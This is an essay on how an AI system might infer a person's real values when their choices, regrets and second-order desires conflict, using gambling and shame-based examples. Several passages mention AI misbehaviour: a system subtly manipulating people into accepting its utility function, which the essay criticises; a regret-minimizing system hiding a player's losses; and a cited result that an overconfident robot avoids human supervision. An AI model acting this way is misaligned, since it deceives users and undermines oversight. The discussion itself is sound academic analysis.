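A player who wakes up every morning wishing they had stayed home seems to have told us which reading of their behavior is right. Armstrong has worked out what follows if a system assumes that expressions of regret are accurate. In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a present. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone.

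Let α be how much more they value the sword than the phone, and β how much they like saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" in general. Let γ and δ be how much more they like saying it after a sword and after a phone. Someone who always chooses the best option will talk this way if

β + γ ≥ 0 ≥ β + δ

Someone who always chooses the worst option will do so if both inequalities point the other way. Neither condition involves α, because chance picked the present. That leaves four readings:

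| Planner | Prefers | What happens when they speak |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best option | Sword | They want to tell the truth, and do |
| Always chooses the best option | Phone | They want to lie, and do |
| Always chooses the worst option | Sword | They want to lie, but blurt out the truth |
| Always chooses the worst option | Phone | They want to tell the truth, but lie by mistake |

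If stated regret is accurate, α cannot be negative. This rules out the two readings on which the person prefers the phone, but not the one on which the person is a hopeless liar who wants the sword.

Now suppose the person can also act to get one present or the other. If they go after the sword and then say they are happy with it, they went about it competently. They might still be good at getting presents and bad at saying how they feel about them, but a planner that works in one case and fails in another takes longer to describe than one that works in both. After enough trials, simplicity favors an honest person who knows how to get what they want. Simplicity alone could not rule out the reversed reading, but regret determines whether one preference is positive or negative, and a planner that works the same way across decisions then determines the same for the others.

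The regret people express isn't always a reliable guide to their values. The person with the phone may express regret because they are talking to the beloved but rather formal relative who bought it. A player whose spouse has just seen the bank statement may claim to hate the casino. Regret can also be taught, so a player whose parents told them that gambling is wicked may feel awful after an evening they enjoyed.

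People can also regret an outcome rather than the choice that led to it. Someone who accepts a bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $100 and a 10 percent chance of losing $10 has chosen well, but will still be sorry one time in ten. If the player regrets gambling only after losing, we learn only that they would rather have won. Regretting it even after a jackpot would be much better evidence of compulsion.

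Armstrong concedes that the accuracy of regret depends on context in complicated ways. A designer could list the exceptions, but a long list would lose the benefit of simplicity. Armstrong also suggests asking people whether the regret that they or others expressed in a given situation was genuine, but asking about others relies on onlookers' judgment again. A system that relied on regret alone might just minimize it, for instance by keeping the player from finding out how much they had lost.

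### Wanting not to want

Some players regret an evening of gambling and also wish they did not want to gamble at all. This wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such wishes central to his account of what a person is. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's desires a second-order desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act has what he called a second-order volition.

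MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture handout on Frankfurt's paper describes two addicts, each of whom wants to take a drug and also wants not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain, while the "wanton" addict has no preference between the two desires. Frankfurt thought an unwilling addict could meaningfully say that he is moved by "a force other than his own," a phrase Rostbøll quotes. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad to be addicted.

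The unwilling player, the willing player and the wanton could all play slot machines every evening in the same way. Frankfurt's distinction settles the first two cases but not the third, because the wanton has no second-order volition for a system to consult. It is also not obvious why the higher-order desire should win, since, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, a wish not to want something is just another desire.

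Armstrong's full research agenda, from 2019, gives meta-preferences influence but not a veto. It aims to combine one person's preferences into a utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world could be. It starts from "partial preferences," which are comparisons people make in their heads between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and not being rich. Each has a weight that reflects its intensity. The theorems about behavior don't rule this out, because partial preferences are part of a person's thinking, not their behavior. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption that the facts about the world don't require.

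The system would find many of these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create the preference it was supposed to uncover. The system would also correct factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the system would keep happiness and respect as preferences, and steer them away from that person if that expectation is wrong.

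Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. Suppose the player's desire to gamble has a weight of 6 and their desire to stay home for the evening has a weight of 4. A meta-preference that halves the weight of gambling lowers it to 3, so the player's desire to stay home is now stronger. If the desire to gamble had started at 10, it would still be stronger after halving, by 5 to 4. Armstrong intends this, since a vague wish to live up to some formal standard shouldn't override a strong love for a particular person. But cravings can be extremely intense. If the system counts them at full strength, a bad enough compulsion will outweigh the player's wish to be rid of it, and the players who most need help won't get it.

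Armstrong expected that if a machine told people their true preferences, they would probably insist on slightly different ones. He suggested that a system with a safe enough utility function might subtly manipulate them toward accepting that function. A reader asked why the system shouldn't let people rebel and change the utility function if that is what they think they want. Anyone who thinks the verdict belongs to the person should side with the reader, because a person who can't reject the system's account of their values is no longer giving the verdict.

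### Which version of the person decides

What someone endorses also depends on when the system asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging from the end. They write τ for everything that happens over some period, including changes in the person, and θ_T for the preferences the person ends up with. The system must then satisfy

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how much the person, looking back, would have preferred a readily available alternative, and ε is the dissatisfaction that designers are willing to tolerate. A player who is furious when the system cancels their taxi to the casino, but grateful a year later, has endorsed the interference.

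But the system helps shape the preferences the person uses to judge it in hindsight. It could satisfy the condition by making the player content to gamble or content to abstain. Kanwal and Tran therefore want further limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. They also discuss a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which permits only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. They think this rule would often lead the system to do nothing.

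Deferring to a past self has the opposite danger. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a person whose assistant keeps a running estimate of their values. At each step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate and the person's current values, while its influence pulls the person back toward the estimate with strength α. The values that would suit the person's circumstances drift steadily, and the person tries to keep up. If we leave out friends and random exploration, the equations imply that the person lags 1 + α/λ times as far behind those values as they would without the assistant. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, that is four times as far. The numbers are illustrative, but an assistant that held the player to a vow from last January could slow a sensible change of mind in the same way.

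Many philosophers would rather consult an idealized version of the person, one who knows all the relevant facts, imagines the alternatives vividly and has time to reflect calmly. This is appealing because someone pinned under a boulder, for example, may be unable to face cutting off their hand to survive, even though they would want to do it if they could think calmly.

Carlsmith finds this view attractive but objects that different idealizations give different answers. In one example, a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. An idealized version of the altruist who has read the book is an egoist who thinks it was a revelation, while a version who hasn't is still an altruist and thinks it is brainwashing. In another example, closer to the slot machine, people who spend time in a machine that induces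 bliss come to regard that bliss as the highest good. We can describe this as an addiction or as the discovery of something they had been missing. Learning all the facts may not help, since the order in which someone learns them could change what they end up valuing.

We could let the person choose the idealization, but people are torn about that too. Letting the idealized person choose is circular, because almost any process, including brainwashing, can produce somebody who approves of that process. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. In practice, the choice of idealization may matter less. If nearly every sensible way of informing and calming the player leaves them wanting to quit, a system doesn't need to identify the best one.

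### Norms a person has absorbed

What a society tells people to value also differs from what they do value. Children hear from parents, teachers and films that it is good to share, to obey their elders and not to pick their noses. Some of these messages make life better for everyone, while others mostly make children easier to manage. None of them describes what the child wants. When such messages conflict with a deep desire, they often add shame without removing the desire, as they did for gay men in societies that condemned homosexuality. A system that learned people's values from these messages would learn what others wish those people valued. Defenders of the norm tie-breaker can reply that they would ask onlookers only whether a behavior reflects the person's real values, but this helps only if onlookers can keep their own morals out of that judgment.

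However, we can't find a person's values just by subtracting society's influence, because people absorb some norms and merely comply with others. Suppose a teenager's friends have taught them that a certain style of clothing is cool. If the clothes now delight them, the taste is theirs, wherever it came from. If thinking about the clothes only makes them worry about fitting in, they value being liked and don't care about the clothes.

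Some people who distinguish values from cravings suggest imagining a thing and noticing whether you long for it. A critic replied that a heroin addict's strongest longing is for heroin. Many slot-machine players likewise long most for the machines, so longing can't distinguish a value from a craving. Asking whether the person endorses the desire on reflection can, at least for an unwilling addict, but absorbed norms have the most influence on what people endorse.

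### Disowning a harmless pleasure

Philosophers and economists have studied this influence as "adaptive preferences." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jon Elster's classic example of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it never wanted them. Elster thought of this as an unconscious process that spares us the discomfort of wanting what we can't have. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum instead emphasize lifelong habituation. Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's beatings were painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Paul Benson's example is a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her looks.

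A person whose parents taught them that dancing is shameful might still dance alone in the kitchen most evenings, feel disgusted with themselves afterwards, and sincerely wish they didn't want to dance. They express regret and have a second-order volition against dancing. They say everything about dancing that the unwilling gambler says about the slot machine. A system that leaves the verdict to them will help them stop, and so enforce their parents' norm more effectively than the parents could.

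Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, responds to cases like Vasanti's by holding that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She relies on a list of central human capabilities, including many that people have long preferred not to grant to women. This approach answers Vasanti's case, but it is not content-neutral, because she uses the list to overrule what some people say they want. Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum's account gives people only one of the two kinds of respect they are owed.

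Other philosophers would accept many of these endorsements. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and mobility, but they value the propriety and social standing it brings. Narayan warns against treating them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy." Marilyn Friedman argues that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband out of religious conviction may be acting on what she cares about most, although Friedman adds that people's reflections are less reliable under such conditions. It would be arrogant to assume that these women can't know their own minds, but deferring to the kitchen dancer in the same way would leave that person ashamed for life.

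### Testing an endorsement

A less drastic response is to keep the person's endorsement as the standard but check how robust it is. Frankfurt's account depends only on the desires a person has now, so if a hypnotist implanted both a desire and a wholehearted endorsement of it, the desire would count as the person's own. John Christman instead counts a desire as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to have it. If the dancer traces their shame to a remark their father made when they were six, and finds that they now resent the remark, the shame is not authentic by Christman's standard.

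Benson doubts that reflection is enough. The student has absorbed the norms about beauty so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquiring them. She would judge how her desire developed by standards she had acquired in the same process.

This is a reason to give people more information and exposure to alternatives. Diana Meyers describes educational programs about female genital cutting that encourage women to explore their own feelings about sexuality and to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture. The programs exercise introspection and imagination, which Meyers thinks an oppressive upbringing can damage. The dancer could likewise spend time with people who dance without shame. If the shame fades, it probably depended on the dancer never having met such people. If it persists, the case for treating it as the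 dancer's own is stronger.

The result depends on the choice of company, though. A few months among cheerful gamblers might also remove the unwilling gambler's regret, and most of us would not conclude that they had really valued gambling all along. Whoever decides which experiences enlighten people and which corrupt them is making a normative assumption. It would be fairer for the dancer to also meet someone who is glad they gave up dancing, and for the gambler to meet contented players as well as former ones. An endorsement that survives both kinds of company is good evidence, but one that changes with the company does not settle the question. Some people will also refuse to take part, perhaps reasonably, if they suspect that the exercise is meant to weaken their faith.

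### Inferring values from other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes a way to infer what someone values from the other things they value, without polling their neighbors or relying on their own verdict. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that Ben hates anchovies, we should think it more likely that he made a mistake. Similarly, if Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine will help, we can infer that she values being vaccinated.

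The proposal aims mainly to predict how people feel about things they have never encountered, and not to break ties, but we can try it on the slot machine. The total value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome x. Suppose the player values paying the rent at 100 and missing it at −100, and knows that an evening of play cuts the chance of paying from 90 to 60 percent. The expected value falls from 80 to 20, an impact of −60. If nothing else is at stake, the evening is worth having only if the thrill is worth more than 60 for its own sake.

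This is useful because it shows how much we have to assume for the enjoyment reading to hold. If the player gives up very little for any other kind of excitement, a thrill worth more than 60 starts to look implausible, and compulsion becomes the better explanation. But the two readings differ over the value of r, and the formula allows it to be large. The formula also doesn't rule out the reversed reading. If we change the sign of every value for its own sake, every impact changes sign too, and the reversed values are as consistent with each other as the originals.

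The method also relies on some assumptions about people in general. As de Font-Reaulx remarks, one can be confident without having met Emmanuel Macron's cousin that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens his health. That inference depends on already believing that he values his health, as people generally do.

The method does better with shame that depends on a false belief. If the dancer disapproves of dancing only because they think it ruins marriages, and they learn that it doesn't, they no longer have a reason to disapprove. Even then, a designer must decide whether the system should act on what the person wants now or on what they would want with accurate beliefs. De Font-Reaulx raises this question about someone who smokes only because they think it is harmless, and leaves it open. If the dancer's shame doesn't depend on another belief, there is no belief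 to correct, and the system is left with two conflicting basic values.

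## The case for not breaking the tie with norms at all

When a person loves to dance but is ashamed of it, some researchers think an AI system can often help them without deciding which of the two conflicting values is real. One view is that norms should determine how the system acts toward people and leave open what anyone privately values. Another is that the system should keep every plausible interpretation of a person's values and do only what is acceptable under all of them, or ask the person.

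### Norms for the assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system shouldn't take anyone's preferences as its ultimate target. People construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms, and these preferences change. If the player would stop gambling after learning the odds, a system can aim for what a better-informed player would want. But preferences also drift, or adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment, and then the new ones are no better informed than the old. To choose between them, a designer needs a standard other than the preferences themselves.

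Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take that standard from the system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it provides information and leaves the decision to the person. It respects the person's values and lets those values change without manipulating the person. It also refuses to harm others. An assistant could do all this for the slot-machine player without knowing whether the player loves the machines. It might book a seat on request, mention what last month's gambling cost, and never bring up the casino first.

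Developers already do something like this, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The people who rate a language model's answers during training usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than saying what they would enjoy reading. These judgments are opinions about what counts as good assistance, though developers call them preferences.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) made a related case by experiment in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. They simulated a robot that looks after a sick person. At each time step, the person has a 10 percent chance of asking for care and a 10 percent chance of asking the robot to stop, and the robot should follow the latest request. In every one of 500 trials, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm trained on correct demonstrations did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 percent of time steps, compared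 with an expected 50 percent for a coin toss.

Kasenberg and colleagues propose searching for a norm instead of a reward function. They write candidate norms in a logic that can express "until," as in "after consent, give care until the person withdraws it." The search favors short norms that the demonstrator obeys much better than a robot acting at random would. They measure how badly a record violates a norm by counting the time steps one would have to delete for the rest to comply.

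They blame the failure of inverse reinforcement learning on its lack of memory, which seems only partly right. The robot's current situation already included whether it had just given care, so a robot that repeated its last action until the next request would have followed the norm. The algorithm couldn't learn this because it attached rewards to situations, and the robot's actions had no effect on what the person asked for next. The same action therefore had the highest expected reward in every situation. This makes the experiment weak evidence against value learning in general, but the norm is a good example of the approach, because a robot can respect consent without knowing why the person wants to be left alone.

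Many existing norms are oppressive, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want systems to adopt whatever norms they find. The people a system affects should negotiate its norms, and each of them should receive a justification they could not reasonably reject. Where actual negotiation would be impractical, the system could follow the norms people would have agreed on. If a system hardly affects anyone except its user, people who disagree can use different systems.

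### Harm and shared morality

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an assistant which serves its user but avoids harming others resembles an application of John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the person's own good. If someone's extravagance leaves them unable to support their family, society may punish them for failing the family, but not for the extravagance. Mill thought society had to tolerate gambling, but he could not decide whether people should be free to run gambling houses, whose owners profit from excess. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't lock the player out of the casino, but an assistant that a casino pays to bring in customers is a harder case.

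Some people think norms should protect more than individuals. In 1957 a British committee led by John Wolfenden recommended legalizing private homosexual acts between consenting adult men, arguing that some private conduct is not the law's business. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, disputed this reasoning in a 1959 lecture, arguing that a society depends on shared ideas about how to live and may disintegrate if they weaken. He concluded that a society may use the law to defend its morality, much as it defends itself against treason.

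Devlin thought the law needed more than a majority's dislike to ban something. He asked what twelve people drawn at random would unanimously condemn after talking it over, and he wanted the law to tolerate as much freedom as a society could survive. His best argument is that behavior that may be harmless in one person can change a society when many people do it. A man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, but a country where half the population did so would be very different, and we have no theory for deciding how many drunkards are too many. Devlin said the same of gambling.

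The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that private vice makes societies collapse. Hart accepted that every society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence, but argued that a society can survive a change in its members' views about sex. He also thought Devlin had confused protecting people with enforcing morality. A law against injuring someone who consents may exist to protect that person, so it doesn't show that we may punish conduct merely because others find it immoral.

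Hart is more convincing than Devlin on whether society would collapse, since England and Wales legalized private homosexual acts in 1967 and did not. But Devlin's point about numbers has some force for a system that millions of people use. Unlike a friend who drives one player to the casino, an assistant that books seats for everybody who asks could change what an ordinary evening is like in a whole town. The residents have reason to want a say in that, even if every player enjoys it.

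Devlin's twelve people would be giving acceptability ratings, and they could condemn gambling while agreeing that the player loves it. Mill would defend the player's freedom without knowing whether the player loves gambling, so neither he nor Devlin needs to break the tie. Hart does, at least sometimes, because he allowed more room than Mill for protecting people from themselves, which requires some idea of what is good for them.

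### What a good assistant still has to know

The harm principle limits what an assistant may force on the player, but an assistant usually isn't forcing anything on anyone. If the player asks it to plan a nice Friday, it has to guess whether that includes the casino, and the harm principle doesn't help it guess.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, but they treat this as distinct from learning how to assist. The two are hard to separate. Their ideal assistant recognizes that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it might dissuade an angry user from acting "against their better nature." To follow these norms, it must judge which of the user's wishes reflect real values and which are only impulses.

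The norms can make such judgments matter less often and make errors less harmful. If an assistant misreads the player, suggesting a concert wastes a few seconds of their time, but canceling their taxi does more harm. This seems to me a real advantage, but it doesn't answer the original question.

### Judging only where choices agree

Economists have their own version of the problem. They traditionally judge whether a policy benefits people by asking what those people would choose, and people's choices often conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to rely on the choices that agree and leave the rest open, without inferring what the person "truly" prefers. They describe each choice by the options available and by the circumstances of choosing, such as the time of day or a number the person has just heard. One option, x, is then better than another, y,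 under this condition:

x P\* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x and y are both available

Suppose the player can spend Friday at the casino, at dinner with a friend, or at home alone. We ask once in the morning, and again in the evening outside the casino, which option the player wants.

| Options | Choice in the morning | Choice outside the casino |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner or home | Dinner | Dinner |
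| Casino or dinner | Dinner | Casino |
| Casino or home | Home | Casino |
| Casino, dinner or home | Dinner | Casino |

The player never stays home when dinner is available, so dinner is better than staying home. But they choose the casino over dinner in the evening and dinner over the casino in the morning, so neither is better than the other. The same goes for the casino and home. A system could use this criterion to suggest dinner to a player who was going to sit at home, but it couldn't rank the casino against either option. Here the criterion ranks one option above another only when the morning player and the evening player agree. Bernheim and Rangel prove that it always works this way when the person faces the same sets of options in every circumstance and chooses consistently within each circumstance.

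The criterion can't rank options in a circle. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, then someone offered all three could not choose any of them, but people do choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion makes finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice that counts.

It does leave gaps, which they accept. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, but walks away with nothing when there are thirty. Neither the jam nor walking away counts as better. Bernheim, in a 2016 defense of the framework, gives the example of someone who would accept amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked. We can conclude only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. On this approach, the bidder who offers €50 for milk chocolate after hearing the number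 60, and €30 after hearing 0, values the chocolate at between €30 and €50.

But the criterion is cautious only when choices conflict. A player who chose the casino every morning as well as every evening would count as better off there, even if they dreaded going. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) cites a similar problem with limited attention, which can lead an economist who uses the criterion to get a person's preferences wrong. If the player never notices the posters for a concert they would love, they never choose the concert, and whatever they do instead counts as better for them.

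Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to set aside choices that people make without understanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, but nobody infers that they want to be hit by a bus. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's ability to forecast rewards, and they recommend relying on choices made away from the cues. If the casino's lights affect the player in this way, we can delete the right-hand column of the table, and both dinner and home then rank above the casino.

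Someone else might delete the other column, arguing that a person can properly appreciate a thrill only in the moment and overthinks it at breakfast. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices alone can't settle such a dispute. Asking the player which of their choices should count doesn't settle it either, because the answer may also depend on the time of day. Brain research leaves the question open too. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) models addiction as a shift of weight from a long-run self to a short-run self, but the result counts as a mistake only if we also decide to judge by the long-run self.

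Bernheim later proposed a narrower definition of a mistaken choice. He would defer to people about what they care about for its own sake, and treat a choice as mistaken only when it rests on a misunderstanding of what it leads to. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers that it contains bananas. It actually contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. We can overrule her choice of box without questioning her taste in fruit. But the unwilling gambler may understand the odds, the cost and the feeling of driving home perfectly well. If so, this rule gives us no reason to discount the evening choices.

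The economist Robert Sugden goes further and gives up judging what is good for a person. As Thoma (2020) explains, Sugden would rank only the sets of options people have and count any strictly larger set as an improvement. This avoids paternalism completely, but a second casino on the player's street would also count as a benefit to the player.

### Acting under several readings

A system could leave two options unranked unless every reading of a person's behavior that it still considers possible supports the same ranking. The result is a partial order. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommends partial orders for systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives, where important objectives conflict and no way of weighing them against each other seems right. Alternatively, the system could attach probabilities to its rankings, such as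 a 70 percent chance that home is better than the casino.

Another argument for keeping some uncertainty is safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves in a simple model that a robot that is certain what people want will avoid their supervision when they choose imperfectly.

Leaving only one comparison open may not resolve a conflict. Suppose different pieces of evidence suggest that the casino is at least as good as dinner, dinner at least as good as home, and home better than the casino. If we drop only the last comparison, the first two still imply that the casino is at least as good as home. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle have to stay open.

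The system then has to act without a complete ranking. It could choose any option that no other option beats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes this rule for people with incomplete preferences. In the Friday example, the rule excludes staying home but permits both dinner and the casino. Eckersley lists other possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for an option that is clearly better, but admits that none is ideal.

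Searching for a better option is often worthwhile. Suppose the system can handle the player's Friday in three ways. The table shows the loss from each option under each reading, which is how much worse it is than the best of the three under that reading.

| Action | Loss if the player enjoys gambling | Loss if the player is acting from compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Book a seat | 0 | 20 |
| Keep the player away | 18 | 0 |
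| Set the rent aside, then let the player decide | 3 | 8 |

Setting the rent aside is never the best action, but it can't go very wrong. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) recommends this kind of choice, the action with the smallest worst-case loss. If even that loss is too large, the system should collect more feedback where it can. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives a stricter procedure for agents that are unsure of their memory. The agent acts only if some action is safe under every possibility it has kept. Otherwise it makes the most useful inquiry, updates and tries again. If no inquiry is useful enough, it defers, hands the matter to someone else or abstains.

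Asking the person also has limits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command. As the person's error rate rises, the robot at first asks more often, but eventually it asks less, because an error-prone person may fail to confirm a command they meant. Someone who makes mistakes 5 percent of the time has about a 77 percent chance of confirming correctly five times in a row. At an error rate of 30 percent, the chance falls to about 17 percent.

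Unlike these slips, a compulsion isn't random. The player outside the casino will keep confirming that they want to gamble, however often the system asks. The same player will give a different answer at breakfast, so whoever decides when to ask may also be deciding the answer. Some people may have no answer yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes preferences that a person could complete by reflecting from those that reflection could complete in several ways and those that nothing can resolve. Asking reliably helps only with the first kind.

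### Absurd readings and contested ones

The table for Friday has only two columns of losses because I left out the absurd readings, which fit the player's behavior just as well. If we restore them, the approach no longer works. Suppose an action is acceptable when, under every reading, it leaves the player no worse off than doing nothing. Anything that helps the player under one reading hurts them under its reverse, so the system can take only actions that make no difference to the player.

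Choosing by the smallest worst-case loss fares a little better. For the player who enjoys gambling, setting the rent aside has a loss of 3 out of a possible 18, so under the reversed reading its loss is 15. That is still the smallest worst-case loss of the three actions, but it is up from 8, and watching the player for longer will never reduce it. If people's feelings can be arbitrarily strong, the rule may not narrow the choice at all. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which every policy then has an unlimited worst-case loss, so all policies tie and the rule permits any of them.

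To avoid this, designers have to exclude the absurd readings. Behavior gives them no grounds for doing so, so they need a normative assumption, which this approach was meant to do without. Its defenders can reply that the assumption may be very small. Designers can exclude the reading on which a parent hates their children and packs their lunches by mistake without deciding whether the player enjoys the slot machines. Nearly everyone agrees about the parent, including people who disagree strongly about the player. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* uses the phrase "incompletely theorized agreement" for a principle that people can accept despite disagreeing about more fundamental questions.

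Even Mill relied on such an assumption. If a man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let anyone seize him and pull him back. Mill thought this wouldn't violate the man's liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river." Nobody has asked the man, and his behavior suggests the opposite. But if the bridge is merely dangerous, Mill would have us warn him and let him decide for himself. Mill thus used a shared assumption to rule out an absurd reading of the man's behavior and left the contested question to him. He made exceptions for children, for the delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. A player who has been at the machine for six hours might well be too absorbed to reflect properly, so the line isn't always clear.

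The assumption doesn't have to mention bridges, or gambling. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers an observer who assumes only that a person falls short of the best they could do by an amount between two limits. This leaves a set of possible reward functions instead of a single answer. To see what it could do for the player, give each reading a score for how well it says the player's day went, from 0 for the worst day they could have had to 100 for the best:

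| Reading of the player | Score for the day |
|---|---|
| Enjoys the machines and makes a few ordinary mistakes | 95 |
| Dreads the machines but otherwise lives sensibly | 80 |
| Wants exactly what they do | 100 |
| Reverse of the player who enjoys the machines | 5 |
| Reverse of the player who dreads them | 20 |
| Wants nothing | None, since no day is better than another |

If we assume that people score between 60 and 98, only the first two readings remain. This excludes the absurd readings without deciding which pleasures are genuine. It also allows for unusual tastes. Somebody who sleeps on a bare floor because they like it has a good day under the reading that they like it, so we keep that reading. They might do much worse if we asked their neighbors which tastes were absurd.

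The numbers are invented, and the limits would be hard to set. Some silly readings would get through, such as one in which the player wants to do everything they do except eat breakfast. More seriously, a person whose addiction ruins most of every day might score 40 on the correct reading. The system would then exclude the one reading that could get them help. Lowering the limit to 30 would keep that reading, but it would also let in more readings in which people fail at nearly everything they try.

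Even sensible limits don't settle whether the player enjoys gambling, and leaving that unsettled can harm them. If they enjoy it, a system that sets aside the rent and otherwise doesn't interfere has done them almost no harm. If they dread it, they have the rent but still spend every evening at the machines, and the system will keep permitting this for as long as it can't rule out that they enjoy it.

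## Do observers judge the person or their own morals?

Onlookers can help a system decide whether a slot-machine player enjoys gambling only if their answers depend on the player, and not just on what they think of gambling. Defenders of the norm tie-breaker expect onlookers to understand other people fairly well. Those who would let the player decide, or leave the tie unbroken, suspect that onlookers mostly judge by their own morals. Experiments can help settle this disagreement.

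Most of the evidence comes from psychological research on the "true self," the part of a person that observers consider most authentic. Researchers describe a person to observers, vary the morality of what that person does, and ask which acts or feelings come from the true self, which is close to judging which ones are genuine.

### One man, two verdicts

In 2014 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment about a man named Mark, whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. Faraci and Shoemaker quote both versions of the story in *Good Selves, True Selves*. In one, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and leads a seminar on resisting same-sex attraction, but he openly admits that he is attracted to men. In the other, Mark is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and teaches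 people to resist their negative feelings about it, but he admits that he has such feelings himself. Each participant read one version and said what belonged to Mark's true self.

| Version and participants | Only his feelings | Both his feelings and his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Mark, judged by liberals | 57% | about 30% |
| Evangelical Mark, judged by conservatives | about 26% | about 42% |
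| Humanist Mark, judged by liberals | 38% | 43% |
| Humanist Mark, judged by conservatives | 68% | about 20% |

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014), liberals were more than twice as likely as conservatives to say that only the evangelical Mark's attraction to men was truly him. Conservatives were nearly twice as likely as liberals to say that only the humanist Mark's discomfort was truly him. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe point out that these answers fit neither the view, often held by philosophers, that the true self lies in a person's considered beliefs, nor the view, common among novelists and poets, that it lies in the urges that reflection holds down. People who followed either theory would give the same answers whatever their politics.

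Most people in both groups counted Mark's feelings as at least part of his true self (between 68 and 88 percent of each group, adding the columns). The groups disagreed mainly about whether his beliefs were also part of it, and both were more likely to leave out a belief they thought was wrong.

This is a problem for the tie-breaker because liberals and conservatives read about the same man. If there is a fact about what the evangelical Mark values, it can't explain why the two groups judged him differently. On the constitutive version of the proposal, shared judgments help define what someone values, so Mark's values would change if he moved to a town with different politics.

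### Repeating the experiments with 803 people

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the other two studies from the 2014 paper with 803 Americans. They left out the study about Mark because it involves religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing subject. According to Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, Lee and Feldman collected no data until reviewers had accepted their plan, so they could not fit their hypotheses to the results.

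In Study 1, participants imagined a person very different from themselves whose behavior had changed. Eight of the stories had a moral side, with topics such as alcoholism, ethnic minorities and police work, and each could show a change for the better or for the worse. Other stories were neutral, such as one about a change of computer. Participants chose whether each change came from the person's true self or "surface self," and rated on a nine-point scale how true the person was now being to themselves.

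Study 2 used personal changes that would each appeal to either conservatives or liberals. The conservative changes included an atheist becoming religious and an unpatriotic person becoming patriotic. The liberal changes included a sexist coming to believe in equality and someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. Participants rated how much each change showed the person's true self emerging.

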